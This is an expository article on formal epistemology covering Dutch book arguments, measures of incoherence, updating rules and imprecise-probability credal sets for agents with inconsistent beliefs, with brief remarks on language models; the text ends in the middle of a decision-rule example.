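# Theories of rational agency for agents with inconsistent beliefs

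## What coherent beliefs are, and why real reasoners fall short

Theories of rational agency describe how an agent should form beliefs and choose actions based on them. The standard theory, shared by much of economics, statistics and philosophy, concerns an agent whose beliefs fit together perfectly. No person has such beliefs, and a computer program that must form opinions on many subjects in limited time cannot guarantee them. Philosophers, logicians and computer scientists have therefore developed theories for agents whose beliefs conflict. These theories bear on artificial intelligence, partly because language models output probabilities that do not fit together, and partly because some arguments that advanced AI will be dangerous rest on the premise that it will be coherent.

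### Credences, utilities and one bad pair of numbers

The standard theory represents a belief as a credence, a degree of belief in a claim that runs from 0 (certainty that the claim is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). Credences are coherent when they obey the axioms of probability:

1. No credence is below 0.
2. A claim that is true by logic alone, such as "it will rain or it will not", has credence 1.
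3. If two claims cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other is true equals the sum of the credences in each.

A claim and its negation cannot both be true, and one of them must be, so coherent credences in the two add up to exactly 1. Suppose an agent has credence 0.6 in some claim A and 0.5 in not-A, for a total of 1.1. No credence in "A or not-A" can make the agent coherent, because a value of 1 violates the third axiom and a value of 1.1 violates the second.

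For choices, the theory adds utilities, which are numbers for how good the agent finds each outcome. An action's expected utility is the sum of its possible outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by the agent's credence in that outcome. The rational action is the one with the highest expected utility. Suppose a ticket pays 1 if A is true and nothing otherwise, and that, for simplicity, utility is money. An agent with credence 0.6 in A and 0.4 in not-A values the ticket at 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6.

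Preferences can also be called coherent, in a different sense, when some set of credences and utilities represents the agent as maximizing expected utility. The philosopher Frank Ramsey showed in 1926 that preferences satisfying certain constraints can always be represented this way, as Hájek recounts in *Dutch Book Arguments*. One constraint is transitivity, which requires anyone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z to prefer X to Z. An agent who violates it seems open to a "money pump", a cycle of trades that drains the agent's money.

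### The Dutch book

Ramsey also remarked in passing that a cunning bettor could make a book against anyone whose credences broke the laws of probability. Assume that the agent treats its credences as prices. If its credence in a claim is 0.6, it will buy or sell, for 0.60, a ticket worth 1 if the claim is true. A bookmaker who meets the agent from the example can then do the following.

1. Sell it a ticket on A for 0.60.
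2. Sell it a ticket on not-A for 0.50. The agent has now paid 1.10.
3. Wait. Whether A turns out true or false, exactly one ticket wins, and it pays 1.

The agent loses 0.10 whether or not A is true, and the bookmaker didn't need to know anything about A. If the agent's credences had been 0.4 and 0.5, the bookmaker would instead have bought both tickets from the agent, paying 0.90 for a certain return of 1.

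A Dutch book is a set of bets like this, each fair by the agent's own credences but together certain to lose money. By the Dutch book theorem, one exists whenever an agent's betting prices violate the axioms. Hájek proves the theorem one axiom at a time. An agent with a negative credence in a claim would pay someone to take a ticket on it, and could never get anything back. An agent with credence 0.9 in a logical truth would accept 0.90 for a ticket that is certain to pay 1. If additivity fails, the bookmaker trades tickets on two incompatible claims against a single ticket on "one or the other"; the payouts cancel, and the agent loses the difference in price.

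By itself this proves little, since coherent agents might be just as exposed, as Hájek points out. The converse theorem, which Kemeny and Lehman proved independently in 1955, rules this out by showing that coherent prices allow no Dutch book. At coherent prices every fair bet has an expected value of zero, so any finite bundle of them does too, whereas a bundle that lost in every case would have a negative expected value.

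A real agent, though, can refuse to bet. Christensen (1996), in *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized*, accepts the critics' point that no bookmaker both knows the agent's credences and can compel it to bet. The agent might even profit, because a bookmaker who bought both tickets from it for 1.10 would give it a sure gain of 0.10. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* adds that bets that are acceptable singly need not be acceptable as a package. Someone with 4 dollars who needs 2 for the bus may accept either of two 2-dollar bets but sensibly refuse to take both.

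Christensen's reply does not rely on the agent actually losing money. A credence of 0.6 justifies 0.60 as a fair price, other things being equal, whether or not the agent ever bets. If anyone can work out, without knowing any facts about the world, that a set of prices guarantees a loss, then something is wrong with the prices, and also with any single set of beliefs that justifies them all. Declining the bets does not fix the beliefs, just as staying silent does not make someone who believes both P and not-P consistent.

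The running example shows the flaw even without a bookmaker, because the agent can evaluate the same purchase in two ways and get different answers. When the agent considers buying the ticket on A for 0.60, it can value the ticket first and then subtract the price, which gives 0.6 × 1 − 0.60 = 0, a fair deal. If it instead weighs the two final results, a gain of 0.40 if A and a loss of 0.60 if not-A, it gets 0.6 × 0.40 − 0.5 × 0.60 = −0.06, a bad deal. Ramsey made a similar objection to incoherent credences, that a person's choice would depend on "the precise form in which the options were offered him".

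The same arithmetic also counts against the usual Dutch book argument. An agent that weighed final results with both of its stated credences would turn down both tickets and lose nothing. The bookmaker's scheme works only if the agent weighs a loss on A by one minus its credence in A, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Brian Hedden with noticing that this assumption is already a good part of the conclusion. The encyclopedia also finds Christensen's version too strong, since a credence makes a price fair only in combination with some way of valuing outcomes. That seems right. The Dutch book still shows that when an incoherent agent uses its credences to evaluate options, they can fail to settle what the options are worth, but it gives no reason to expect that the agent will go broke.

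### Why a limited reasoner cannot guarantee coherence

An agent can repair credences of 0.6 and 0.5 as soon as it notices them, but incoherence is harder to repair when the logical relations between claims are hard to see. Consider the claim that the digit in the 10³⁰th decimal place of pi, far beyond any that people have computed, is a 7. A sensible person gives this a credence of 0.1. But arithmetic determines the digit, so the claim is either mathematically true or mathematically false. If the second axiom covers mathematical truths, the only coherent credence is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, so 0.1 is incoherent either way. Coherence in this sense requires logical omniscience, the idealization that an agent knows every logical consequence of what it believes. Hájek acknowledges that this kind of rationality suits logically omniscient agents rather than humans.

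If the second axiom covered only the tautologies of propositional logic (the logic of "and", "or" and "not"), it would permit the 0.1. It would also permit sure losses, because a ticket against a mathematical truth loses in every possible circumstance. But the strict reading does not give a limited reasoner good advice either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who must post odds on a claim that they know is either a logical truth or a logical falsehood. A blind guess of 1 or 0 might avoid the sure loss that comes with any number in between, but a number in between reflects the evidence better. More computing time would not fully solve the problem, because no procedure can decide for every sentence whether it is a logical truth.

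Within propositional logic a mechanical check exists, but it can take far too long. Suppose that Ann, Bob and Cleo each voted yes or no, and that an agent has credence 0.7 in each of three claims: that Ann and Bob voted differently, that Bob and Cleo did, and that Ann and Cleo did. Any two of these credences are coherent together, so an agent that compared its beliefs only two at a time would never find a fault. But the three together are incoherent. Since there are only two ways to vote, at most two of the claims can be true at once, so coherent credences in them add up to at most 2, and these add up to 2.1.

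Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou (1988), in *Probabilistic Satisfiability*, studied the general form of this check. Given a list of claims built from n yes-or-no variables, and a probability for each claim, they asked whether any single probability distribution yields all those probabilities. Such a distribution puts a weight on each of the 2ⁿ ways to make the variables true or false. For 300 variables that is about 10⁹⁰ weights, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. If the list is consistent, some distribution yields it with at most one more nonzero weight than there are claims, so a proposed solution is quick to verify. But the problem is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can verify quickly. It stays NP-hard even when each claim involves at most two variables, although it is easy to check whether such claims can all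 be true together.

The proof turns the colouring of a graph, which can be pictured as a map, into a question about credences. Suppose an agent gives each country a probability of 1/3 of being red, 1/3 of being green and 1/3 of being blue, and is certain that no country has two colours and that no two neighbours share one. If some distribution fits all these credences, every case with positive probability is a legal colouring of the map. Conversely, anyone who has a legal colouring can rotate its colours to get two more, and giving each of the three a probability of 1/3 produces a distribution that fits. A fast general test for coherence would therefore also quickly determine whether three colours are enough.

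Nobody knows a fast method for such problems. Whether one exists is the P versus NP question, which the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), ranks as the biggest open problem in mathematics now that the Riemann hypothesis has a proof. Most computer scientists expect that no fast method exists, according to Basu and Sabin's *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* (2026). Fortnow adds that programs may still do well on the cases people care about. Georgakopoulos and colleagues found a fast algorithm for two-variable claims whose connections, unlike those among Ann, Bob and Cleo, never form a loop. This kind of hardness removes the guarantee of coherence but leaves open how often a given reasoner achieves it.

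Coherence alone is easy to achieve. An agent could answer all its yes-or-no questions at random, then give credence 1 to whatever those answers make true and 0 to everything else. Its credences would pass every propositional test of coherence but be useless. The difficulty is being coherent while keeping the credences that the evidence supports.

### Three conditions behind the same two numbers

Someone who hears an agent give 0.6 for A and, later, 0.5 for not-A does not yet know what is wrong with it.

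The agent may have no settled credence in A. It may never have considered A before being questioned, and then have given one number followed by a different one. Many people are in this state about a remote digit of pi, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as a reasonable response to a claim whose logical status is a complete mystery. Such an agent may have no price at which it would both buy and sell a bet on A.

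The agent may instead hold both credences firmly at the same time. This is incoherence in the strict sense, and the Dutch book theorem applies to it directly.

An agent's probabilities may also vary with the situation. In one setting it might assign 0.6 to A and 0.4 to not-A, and in another 0.5 to each. Both pairs are coherent, and the conflict appears only when someone compares the two settings. To exploit it, a bookmaker would have to sell the agent a bet on A in the first setting and a bet on not-A in the second.

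Philosophers have sometimes treated clashing credences and answers that vary between situations as the same problem. Brad Armendt described openness to a Dutch book as "divided-mind" inconsistency, in which a person gives two evaluations to the same option. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives cases of incoherence that involve no such division. A person who has not heard that Fermat's Last Theorem has been proved may be less than certain of it, and a single credence below 1 in a necessary truth is enough for incoherence on the wider readings of the second axiom. Having the same confidence in every claim is also incoherent. An agent with no view needs to think or look for evidence, one with clashing credences needs to change at least one of them, and one whose answers vary may only need to use in one situation what it already uses in the other. Asking both questions together, repeatedly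 and in several settings, would help to tell these agents apart.

### Explosion

The problem is worse for beliefs without degrees. In classical logic, a contradiction implies every claim, a rule called explosion. If an agent believes both A and not-A, those beliefs together imply, for example, that Paris is in Peru.

1. A is true, so "A or B" is true.
2. "A or B" is true and A is not, so B is true.

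Logical omniscience, or believing every consequence of one's beliefs, is an ideal for a consistent agent. An inconsistent agent that achieved it would believe everything, so its beliefs could no longer favour one action over another.

Assigning numerical credences to beliefs does not stop an inconsistency from spreading if the agent reasons classically about those numbers. Suppose its credence is 0.6 in A and 0.5 in not-A. By the probability axioms, its credence in A is also 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. It follows that 0.6 = 0.5, and so 0.1 = 0. Multiplying both sides by a suitable number makes any number equal to 0, so every credence equals every other.

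### What a theory of inconsistent agency has to supply

An agent with conflicting beliefs still has to act, often before it has found the conflict. A theory that tells it how to do so rationally needs four parts:

- a way to represent the beliefs as they are, with both the 0.6 and the 0.5 on record and without every other claim following from them;
- a measure of the conflict, by which 0.6 and 0.5 come out as a smaller fault than 0.9 and 0.9;
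- a rule for revision, which chooses among the many coherent replacements, such as 0.6 and 0.4, or 0.5 and 0.5, or something in between;
- a rule for action, which tells the agent what to pay for the ticket on A while the conflict is still there.

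## Measuring how incoherent a set of beliefs is

If each winning ticket pays 1, a bookmaker can guarantee a profit of 0.10 from the agent with credences of 0.6 in A and 0.5 in not-A, and 0.80 from an agent with a credence of 0.9 in each. The size of the guaranteed loss therefore seems like a natural measure of incoherence.

### Loss relative to the size of the bets

The size of a Dutch book loss doesn't measure how incoherent an agent is, because the bookmaker chooses the stakes. If the tickets pay 2 instead of 1, every price doubles and so does the loss. With large enough tickets, even a slightly incoherent agent can lose any sum. For this reason *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), a paper on how well language-model agents reason with probabilities, uses the Dutch book only as a yes-or-no test of coherence.

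To compare agents, one has to divide the loss by something that grows with the bets. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1998), in *Two Measures of Incoherence*, divide it by the money in escrow, which is what a party must put down to cover the most it could lose on each bet. When the agent buys the ticket on A for 0.60, it puts down 0.60 and the bookmaker puts down the remaining 0.40 of the payout. On the ticket on not-A, each puts down 0.50. The agent's escrow therefore comes to 1.10 and the bookmaker's to 0.90, which gives two possible measures:

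- the rate of loss, which divides by the agent's escrow: 0.10 / 1.10, or about 0.09;
- the rate of profit, which divides by the bookmaker's escrow: 0.10 / 0.90, or about 0.11.

In both cases the degree of incoherence is the highest rate that the bookmaker can reach by varying the stakes. Here equal stakes are best either way, but the best set of bets can depend on the denominator. In *How Sets of Coherent Probabilities May Serve as Models for Degrees of Incoherence* (1999), the same three researchers consider credences of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2 in three events, exactly one of which must happen. A bookmaker who sells tickets on all three collects 1.50 and pays out 1, gaining 0.50 on the bookmaker's escrow of 1.50, a rate of 1/3. Selling only the tickets on the 0.6 and 0.7 events gains at least 0.30 on an escrow of 0.70, a higher rate of 3/7. Relative to the agent's escrow, selling all three tickets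 is better, with a rate of 1/3 compared with about 0.23 for selling two.

De Bona and Staffel (2021) point out in *Updating Incoherent Credences* that escrow works badly for credences in logical truths. An agent with credence 0.99 in a logical truth will sell a ticket on it for 0.99 and then have to pay 1. It puts 0.01 in escrow and loses all of it, so its rate of loss is 1. An agent with credence 0 in the same truth puts 1 in escrow and also loses all of it, so the rate of loss is the same for a tiny error as for the largest possible one.

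Dividing the loss by the stakes avoids this. The stake of a bet is the total both parties put down, which for a ticket is its payout. The divisor can be the largest single stake, which gives 0.10 / 1 = 0.10 in the running example, or the sum of the stakes, which gives 0.10 / 2 = 0.05.

### Distance to the nearest coherent credences

Computer scientists came to the same problem from a different direction. The builders of an expert system may collect probabilities from several specialists and find that no single distribution fits them all. Thimm (2009), in *Measuring Inconsistency in Probabilistic Knowledge Bases*, measures such a conflict by the smallest total adjustment that would remove it, without any mention of betting. Other ways of measuring distance give other versions of the same idea:

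I(c) = the minimum of d(c, c\*) over all coherent c\*

Here c is the agent's list of credences, c\* is a coherent list for the same claims, and d is a distance.

When the only propositions are A and not-A, the coherent pairs of credences form a straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The agent's pair, (0.6, 0.5), lies just off this line, and the nearest point on it is (0.55, 0.45). Moving there changes each credence by 0.05, so the total change is 0.10, the largest single change is 0.05, and the straight-line distance is about 0.07.

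If only the total change matters, (0.55, 0.45) is one of many equally close coherent pairs. The agent could lower the 0.6 to 0.5, lower the 0.5 to 0.4, or split the reduction between them, and the total would still be 0.10. Total change therefore measures how incoherent the credences are but doesn't determine how to correct them. Minimizing the largest change or the straight-line distance gives only (0.55, 0.45).

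Finger (2016), in *Practical Reasoning, Inconsistency and Modelling*, notes that total change and largest change are the easiest of these distances to compute, because they reduce to linear programs, a well-understood type of optimization problem. They are still hard to compute, because each distance is zero exactly when the credences are coherent, and deciding whether credences are coherent is NP-hard.

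### Why the two approaches agree

The values 0.10 and 0.05 have now come up twice, first as losses and then as distances. Half of the explanation takes only a few lines. Let the agent's credences be q₁, …, qₙ, let p₁, …, pₙ be any coherent credences in the same claims, and let s₁, …, sₙ be the stakes, with a minus sign where the agent sells. By the lights of the coherent credences, the agent's expected loss is

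s₁(q₁ − p₁) + … + sₙ(qₙ − pₙ).

The guaranteed loss is the agent's smallest possible loss, so it cannot exceed this sum, which is an average of the possible losses. If no stake is larger than 1, the sum is at most the total change from q to p. If the sizes of the stakes add up to 1, it is at most the largest single change. These bounds hold for every coherent p, and the p nearest to q gives the lowest one. In the running example, the lowest upper bounds are 0.10 and 0.05. The bookmaker reaches them with two tickets that pay 1 each and two tickets that pay 0.50 each, respectively.

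De Bona and Finger (2015), in *Measuring inconsistency in probabilistic logic*, proved that for any finite list of probability claims, the bookmaker can reach the upper limit on the sure loss. If each stake is capped at 1, the greatest sure loss equals the smallest total change that restores coherence. If the stakes sum to 1, it equals the smallest value the largest single change can take when coherence is restored. With a suitable definition of distance, the result extends to conditional probabilities. De Bona's thesis summary, *Measuring Inconsistency in Probabilistic Knowledge Bases*, which shares its title with Thimm's paper, explains that the result gave a monetary interpretation to distances that critics had called merely geometrical. It also provided efficient methods for computing the betting measures.

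The choice between total change and largest change still matters. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.6 in each of 100 unrelated claims and 0.5 in each of their negations. If the agent repairs 99 of the pairs, the total change needed for coherence falls from 10 to 0.10, but the largest change needed stays at 0.05. De Bona and Staffel prefer total change because largest change reflects only the worst fault. However, total change makes agents with many opinions look worse than agents with few. Thimm suggests dividing it by the number of claims, though an agent could then improve its score by adding trivial, coherent opinions.

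### What a good measure should satisfy

Thimm did not simply pick a distance, but first wrote down what any measure of inconsistency ought to do. The list uses the notion of a minimal conflict, which is an inconsistent set of claims that would become consistent if any one of them were missing. The main postulates are these:

- Consistency: the measure is zero if the claims are consistent and positive if they are not.
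- Monotonicity: adding a claim never lowers it.
- Super-additivity: two sets with no claims in common score at least as much together as the sum of their separate scores.
- Independence: adding a claim that belongs to no minimal conflict leaves the score unchanged.
- Penalty: adding a claim that does belong to a minimal conflict raises it.
- Continuity: a small change in the probabilities changes the score only a little.

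De Bona and Finger proved that no measure can satisfy consistency, independence and continuity together, although Thimm believed that total change does. Consistency requires a measure to give a score of zero to consistent claims and a positive score to inconsistent ones. A measure that failed to do this would hardly measure inconsistency, so the real conflict is between independence and continuity.

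A medical example from De Bona shows why. Three doctors describe patients with a certain disease. The first says that at least 60% have both symptom S and symptom T, the second that at least 50% have S but not T, and the third that at most 80% have S. The first two statements already conflict, because together they imply that at least 110% of patients have S. The third is consistent with either of the others alone, so it belongs to no minimal conflict, and independence requires that leaving it out not change the measured incoherence.

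As the 60% is gradually lowered to 50%, the conflict between the first two statements shrinks, and it disappears at exactly 50%. By consistency and continuity, the score for those two statements must fall to zero. By independence, the score for all three equals the score for those two as long as the percentage is above 50%, so it must approach zero as well, and by continuity it must be zero at 50%. But at 50% the first two statements imply that every patient has S, which contradicts the third, so the three are still inconsistent and their score must be positive.

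De Bona and Finger give up independence, which seems right, since the third doctor's statement contributes to the incoherence in this example. If the first two doctors settled their differences without the third, they could agree on 50% each and still contradict the third. Total change is accordingly 0.1 for the first two statements but 0.3 for all three. De Bona and Finger replace independence with a weaker postulate, which exempts a claim only if it would stay out of every minimal conflict even after the other claims were loosened. Finger reports that infinitely many measures satisfy this postulate together with consistency and continuity, including all the distances above, so these postulates narrow the choice of measure but don't determine it. There are now many more postulates. Thimm (2017), in *On the Compliance of Rationality Postulates for Inconsistency Measures*, checked 15 measures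 against 18 postulates.

### Whether it is better to be less incoherent

In *Unsettled Thoughts* (2019), the philosopher Julia Staffel argues that an agent that will never be fully coherent can still have reason to care how incoherent it is. If coherence is worth having because it brings some benefit, approaching coherence is worthwhile when that benefit increases as the agent gets closer. Staffel considers two benefits, resistance to Dutch books and accuracy.

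Measuring accuracy requires a scoring rule. The best known, the Brier score, takes the gap between each credence and the truth (1 for a true claim, 0 for a false one), squares it and adds up the results, so a lower score is more accurate. It is strictly proper, meaning an agent with coherent credences always expects its own to score better than any others. An agent with credence 0.6 in A expects credence x in A to score 0.6(1 − x)² + 0.4x², which is lowest at x = 0.6. If the rule added up the gaps without squaring them, the expected score would be 0.6(1 − x) + 0.4x. That is lowest at x = 1, so the agent would expect a credence of 1 to score better than its own 0.6.

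The following table gives Brier scores for the running example and for three coherent replacements.

| Credences in A and not-A | Score if A is true | Score if A is false | Greatest sure loss, stakes up to 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6, 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.61 | 0.10 |
| 0.55, 0.45 | 0.405 | 0.605 | 0 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.6, 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.72 | 0 |

All three replacements remove the sure loss and require the same total change, but only (0.55, 0.45) is more accurate whether or not A is true. Moving to (0.5, 0.5) makes the agent less accurate if A is true, and moving to (0.6, 0.4) makes it less accurate if A is false. The move to (0.55, 0.45) brings the agent closer to both possible truths, (1, 0) and (0, 1), because they are the ends of the line of coherent pairs and the move is at right angles to that line.

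De Bona and Staffel prove the general version in *Graded Incoherence for Accuracy-Firsters* (2017). For suitable pairs of incoherence and accuracy measures, certain ways of becoming less incoherent always improve accuracy, although reducing incoherence is not the same as improving accuracy. For a typical strictly proper scoring rule, moving straight toward the nearest coherent credences always improves accuracy. Each rule has its own measure of distance, so the direction can differ between rules. There is no such guarantee if accuracy is measured by adding up the plain gaps between credences and truth values. The original credences then score 0.9 if A is true and 1.1 if it is false, and no coherent pair scores lower in both cases.

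### Konek's objection

According to Staffel, an agent can become more accurate and harder to exploit through the same change to their credences. Konek (2022) accepts this in *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value*, but denies that being harder to exploit means having better credences to act on.

Konek takes up a case from earlier work by Easwaran, Fitelson and Joyce. Joshua knows that a coin has a 0.2 chance of landing heads. His credence in heads is rightly 0.2, but his credence in tails is also 0.2. The nearest coherent pair is (0.5, 0.5). If Joshua moves there, his Brier score improves from 0.68 to 0.50 however the coin lands, and his sure loss, as a share of the total stakes, falls from 0.3 to 0. Yet the evidence supports (0.2, 0.8). Moving there doesn't guarantee a better score, because he would score 1.28 if the coin landed heads and 0.08 if it landed tails. But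 given the known chances, his expected score would be 0.32, much better than 0.50.

Joshua then has to choose between two options. Option F is worth 3 if the coin lands heads and 4 if it lands tails, while option G is worth −1 on heads and 6 on tails. By the true chances, F is worth 3.8 and G is worth 4.6. Anyone whose credence in heads is below 1/3 will choose G, so Joshua would choose correctly with his original credence of 0.2. After moving to 0.5, he chooses F. His credence in tails doesn't favour G either, since it would need to exceed 2/3 to do so. In this case, the change that made Joshua harder to exploit also led him to choose the worse option.

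Staffel suggests moving straight to the nearest coherent credences only when the agent has no idea which credence is at fault. Konek acknowledges this but objects to using exploitability as the measure. A step toward (0.2, 0.8) reduces Joshua's exploitability by as much as a comparable step toward (0.5, 0.5), so we can't tell from exploitability which credences would guide action better. As Konek remarks, conspiracy theorists and expert forecasters may both be perfectly coherent, but the forecasters' credences lead to better decisions.

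Konek repairs this by also measuring practical value with strictly proper scoring rules. The Brier score illustrates how these rules are connected to good decisions. Suppose someone offers an agent tickets that pay 1 if A is true, at prices spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the agent buys every ticket priced below its credence x in A. If A is true, the agent misses a profit on each ticket priced above x, and the missed profit averages (1 − x)²/2 over the whole range of prices. If A is false, it loses the price of each ticket it bought, and this loss averages x²/2 over the same range. In both cases, the average is half the Brier score for x. An agent that is offered some prices more often than others needs a different scoring rule.

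With this replacement, Konek proves that some way of moving toward coherence is certain to improve both accuracy and practical value, provided that the scoring rules for the two are "sufficiently similar". The guarantee covers a range of possible decisions taken together, so it is compatible with Joshua's mistake over F and G. The guaranteed improvement also need not be the best one available, and Joshua does better to follow the evidence. Reducing incoherence therefore helps reliably only when it is done in certain ways, and these matter most to an agent that cannot tell which of its credences is wrong.

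### Learning from incoherent beliefs

Agents also have to revise their credences when they learn something. The standard rule for coherent agents is conditionalization: on learning B, the new credence in A should be the old credence in "A and B" divided by the old credence in B. One argument for this rule is that if an agent plans to update in any other way, a bookmaker who knows the plan can guarantee the agent a loss by offering some bets before the agent learns whether B is true and some after. This argument doesn't help an incoherent agent choose a plan, because it faces a sure loss whatever it plans. In *Updating Incoherent Credences*, De Bona and Staffel therefore consider the size of the loss. On their view, a good plan does not increase the greatest sure loss, with stakes capped at 1. They call this tolerant conditionalization, and for coherent agents it is the same as the standard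 rule.

Their example has two agents, Jane and Clara, with the same credences:

- 0.4 in "A and B"
- 0.4 in "not-A and B"
- 0.9 in B
- 0.1 in not-B

Both agents have a credence of 0.4 in "A and B" and 0.4 in "not-A and B". These should add up to their credence in B, which is 0.9, but they fall short by 0.1, so a bookmaker can take 0.10 from either agent. The smallest repair is to raise the two credences by a total of 0.1. If the whole increase goes to "not-A and B", the credence in A given B is 0.4/0.9 = 4/9. If it all goes to "A and B", the credence in A given B is 0.5/0.9 = 5/9. Planning to adopt any credence in A from 4/9 to 5/9 on learning B therefore doesn't increase an agent's greatest sure loss. Jane plans to adopt 0.5, so her greatest sure loss stays at 0.10. Clara plans to adopt 0.3, which raises hers to 0.23.

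Dividing one stated credence by another, as the standard rule does, can go wrong here. Suppose the credence in not-B were 0.2 instead of 0.1. The smallest repair would then be to lower the credence in B to 0.8 and leave the two credences of 0.4 unchanged, and the only plan that adds no loss would be 0.5. The standard rule would still give 0.4 / 0.9 = 4/9, which raises the greatest sure loss from 0.10 to about 0.14. Dividing 0.4 by the sum of the two 0.4s gives 0.5, which adds no loss in either version. Schervish and colleagues found a similar result in 1999. If an agent's credences in three exclusive events, one of which must happen, add up to less than 1, this kind of division never raises the bookmaker's rate of profit.

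The same standard applies to new opinions. Suppose the agent with 0.6 in A and 0.5 in not-A must now give a credence in a third claim, which is equivalent to A although the agent has not noticed. Any credence from 0.5 to 0.6 leaves its total incoherence at 0.10, whereas 0.7 doubles it. Staffel showed that the agent can always choose a credence that does not increase its total incoherence. A credence of 0.55 conflicts with the 0.6, so it should raise the score under Thimm's penalty postulate, which total change therefore violates too. If the agent learns nothing and wants to become coherent, tolerant conditionalization allows it to adopt any pair from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.6, 0.4), but it needs some other reason, such as accuracy or evidence, to choose among them.

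De Bona and Staffel offer this as a way to tell better updates from worse ones, however the agent arrived at them. They do not present it as a procedure that a limited reasoner could follow, because finding the nearest coherent credences would require solving the same hard problem that kept the agent from being coherent. They also allow for exceptions. An agent that discovers which mistake caused its incoherence should correct that mistake, even if a smaller correction is available.

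## Representing belief by a set of probabilities

The measures of incoherence above apply to an agent that has exactly one credence in each claim. Many agents, such as someone who knows nothing about a coin's bias, have no single settled credence. A credence of 0.5 in heads would misdescribe this person, because it is also the right credence for someone who has watched the coin land heads in 50 of 100 tosses.

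The standard model for such an agent is a credal set, which is a nonempty, closed and convex set of probability distributions. "Convex" means the set contains every weighted average of its members, and "closed" means it includes its boundary. The philosopher Isaac Levi introduced the term, and in 1991 the statistician Peter Walley published a general theory of such beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares a credal set to a committee whose members each have coherent credences and together make up one agent's opinion. The committee for the well-tested coin has one member, with credence 0.5 in heads, while the committee for the unknown coin may have a member for every credence from 0 to 1.

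### Buying and selling prices

A credal set gives each bet a lower expectation, which is the smallest expected value that any member of the set assigns to the bet, and an upper expectation, which is the largest. On Walley's interpretation, the agent will buy the bet at any price up to the lower expectation and sell it at any price above the upper one.

Suppose the members' credences in A run from 0.4 to 0.7. The agent buys a ticket on A for up to 0.40 and sells one for 0.70 or more. Its credences in not-A run from 0.3 to 0.6, so it buys that ticket for up to 0.30 and sells it for 0.60 or more. The two buying prices add up to only 0.70, which would allow a Dutch book if they were ordinary credences. But the bookmaker would have to buy the tickets from this agent for 0.70 and 0.60, and would lose 0.30. At prices between its buying and selling prices, the agent neither buys nor sells. An agent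 with a single credence can't do this, since it always finds at least one side of a bet acceptable.

### Sure loss, coherent prices and natural extension

An agent can also define its credal set by naming the most it would pay for each of a few tickets with uncertain payoffs. The set contains every probability distribution under which each ticket's expected payoff is at least its price. If no distribution meets this condition, some combination of purchases at these prices loses money whatever happens. The agent therefore avoids sure loss exactly when its credal set is not empty.

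Buying prices can avoid sure loss and still be incoherent in Walley's sense, which requires that no price be lower than the others imply. Suppose that A and B cannot both be true, and that an agent would pay up to 0.30 for a ticket on A, 0.40 for one on B, and 0.60 for one on "A or B". No bundle of these purchases is certain to lose money. But the first two tickets together pay exactly what the third does, and the agent would pay 0.70 for the pair, so its price of 0.60 for the third is too low. Coherence is therefore stricter than avoiding sure loss, and it is a condition on prices, not on credences.

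Natural extension is the procedure that corrects such prices and also sets prices for new bets. Let g₁, …, gₙ be bets that the agent already accepts, with their prices subtracted. Its price for a new bet h is the highest λ₀ for which there are numbers λ₁, …, λₙ, none of them negative, such that

h − λ₀ − (λ₁g₁ + … + λₙgₙ) ≥ 0 in every possible case.

In other words, buying h for λ₀ must always turn out at least as well as some bundle of bets the agent already accepts. Here the bundle is one ticket on A and one on B, which gives λ₀ = 0.70 for "A or B". This is also the lowest probability any distribution in the credal set gives "A or B". The two calculations agree in general, as Benavoli, Facchini and colleagues (2017) explain in *Sum-Of-Squares for bounded rationality*.

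Natural extension gives only the bounds that follow from the credences an agent already has. If an agent has credence 0.7 in X and 0.6 in Y but does not know how they are related, its credence in "X and Y" ranges from 0.3, where the two overlap as little as possible, to 0.6, where Y never happens without X. Multiplying the two credences to get 0.42 would assume that X and Y are independent.

### Why 0.6 and 0.5 leave the set empty

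Now suppose the agent would pay 0.60 for a ticket on A and 0.50 for one on not-A. The first price requires the probability of A to be at least 0.6, and the second requires it to be at most 0.5. No distribution satisfies both requirements, so the credal set is empty.

Natural extension then breaks down. Buying one ticket of each kind loses 0.10 for certain, and an agent that accepts this pair also accepts k pairs, for a loss of 0.10k. When k is large enough, this loss is worse than that from any single purchase, however overpriced. The formula therefore sets no upper limit on λ₀, and the agent would have to pay any price for any bet. This corresponds to explosion in classical logic, where a contradiction entails every statement.

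Credal sets can thus represent missing opinions but not conflicting ones, so an agent with conflicting opinions has to weaken or merge them first. One way to weaken them is to lower both prices by the same amount until some distribution fits, which happens at 0.55 and 0.45, the nearest coherent pair from the previous section. To merge them, the agent can treat its 0.6 for A and 0.5 for not-A as the opinions of two advisers, one with credences of 0.6 in A and 0.4 in not-A and the other with 0.5 in each, and keep all the weighted averages of the two. The credences in A then range from 0.5 to 0.6, so the agent buys a ticket on A for at most 0.50 and sells one for at least 0.60. Levi recommended such sets for groups whose members disagree, and argued that a single person can be in conflict in the same way.

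Merging loses information, because an agent whose evidence shows only that the chance of A is between 0.5 and 0.6 has the same set. The averages can also contain opinions neither adviser holds. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two people agree that X and Y are independent, but one gives each claim a probability of 1/3 and the other gives each 2/3. The average of their distributions gives X and Y a probability of 1/2 each and their conjunction 5/18, whereas independence would require 1/4. A group that adopts this average therefore treats Y as evidence for X, which both members deny.

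### Choosing with a set

The members of a credal set may disagree about which option is best. Three rules for this situation are widely used:

- Maximin: choose the option whose lowest expected value across the set is highest.
- E-admissibility, which is Levi's rule: choose any option that at least one member ranks highest.
- Maximality, which goes with Walley's theory: choose any option unless every member prefers the same alternative to it.

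To compare them, take the merged set, in which credences in A range from 0.5 to 0.6. The agent may make one trade with a dealer, either buying a ticket on A for 0.54 or selling one for 0.56, or it may do nothing.

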